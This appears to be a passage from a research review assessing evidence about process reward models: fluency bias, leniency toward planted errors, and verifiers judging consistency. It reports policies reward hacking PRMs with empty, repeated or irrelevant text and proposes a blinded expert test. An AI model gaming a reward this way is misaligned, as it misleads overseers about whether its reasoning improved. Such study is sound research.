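The small effect of rewording is weaker evidence against the view that PRMs reward fluency. GPT-4o's rewritten steps are probably as fluent as the originals, so even a pure fluency detector would score them about the same. The result rules out a strong dependence on particular phrases in ordinary solutions. It is less informative about properties such as layout, which many of the internal features that Dontsov's team identified in the same PRM respond to.

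The phrase fits the Skywork PRMs better, because the larger one's scores changed only slightly when assumptions were inserted, and the smaller one gave high scores to a policy that solved almost no problems. But a score meant to predict success doesn't directly test whether each step is correct, and the problems were far too hard for the policy.

Good evidence supports a more limited claim, that several PRMs are lenient toward doubtful steps. The Qwen PRM, for example, accepts most of the planted errors in PRMBench. Unbalanced labels may contribute, but GenPRM-7B shows that PRMs don't have to err toward leniency. The choice of threshold also accounts for part of the problem.

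Xu's claim that verifiers mainly check whether the text is consistent also has reasonable support. It would explain why verifiers can choose well without being given the problem and why changed numbers have such a large effect. If so, verifiers would be more likely to miss a coherent solution to the wrong problem than fluent nonsense in general.

The best-supported concern is that PRM scores can be informative about a policy's solutions early in training but become misleading as the policy learns what earns a high score. This reward hacking appeared with classifier PRMs and a generative PRM, and in both mathematics and agent tasks. Many of the tricks used empty, repeated or irrelevant text, which a human reader would not mistake for careful reasoning.

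A direct test of the original hypothesis would start with a policy that already solves some of its training problems and train it on a PRM's scores. Experts would mark each step in solutions from before and after training as correct or incorrect, without knowing which solutions came from which stage. If the scores rose but the share of correct steps stayed the same, the policy would have learned to write steps that only looked more correct. If both rose, at least part of the gain would come from better reasoning.
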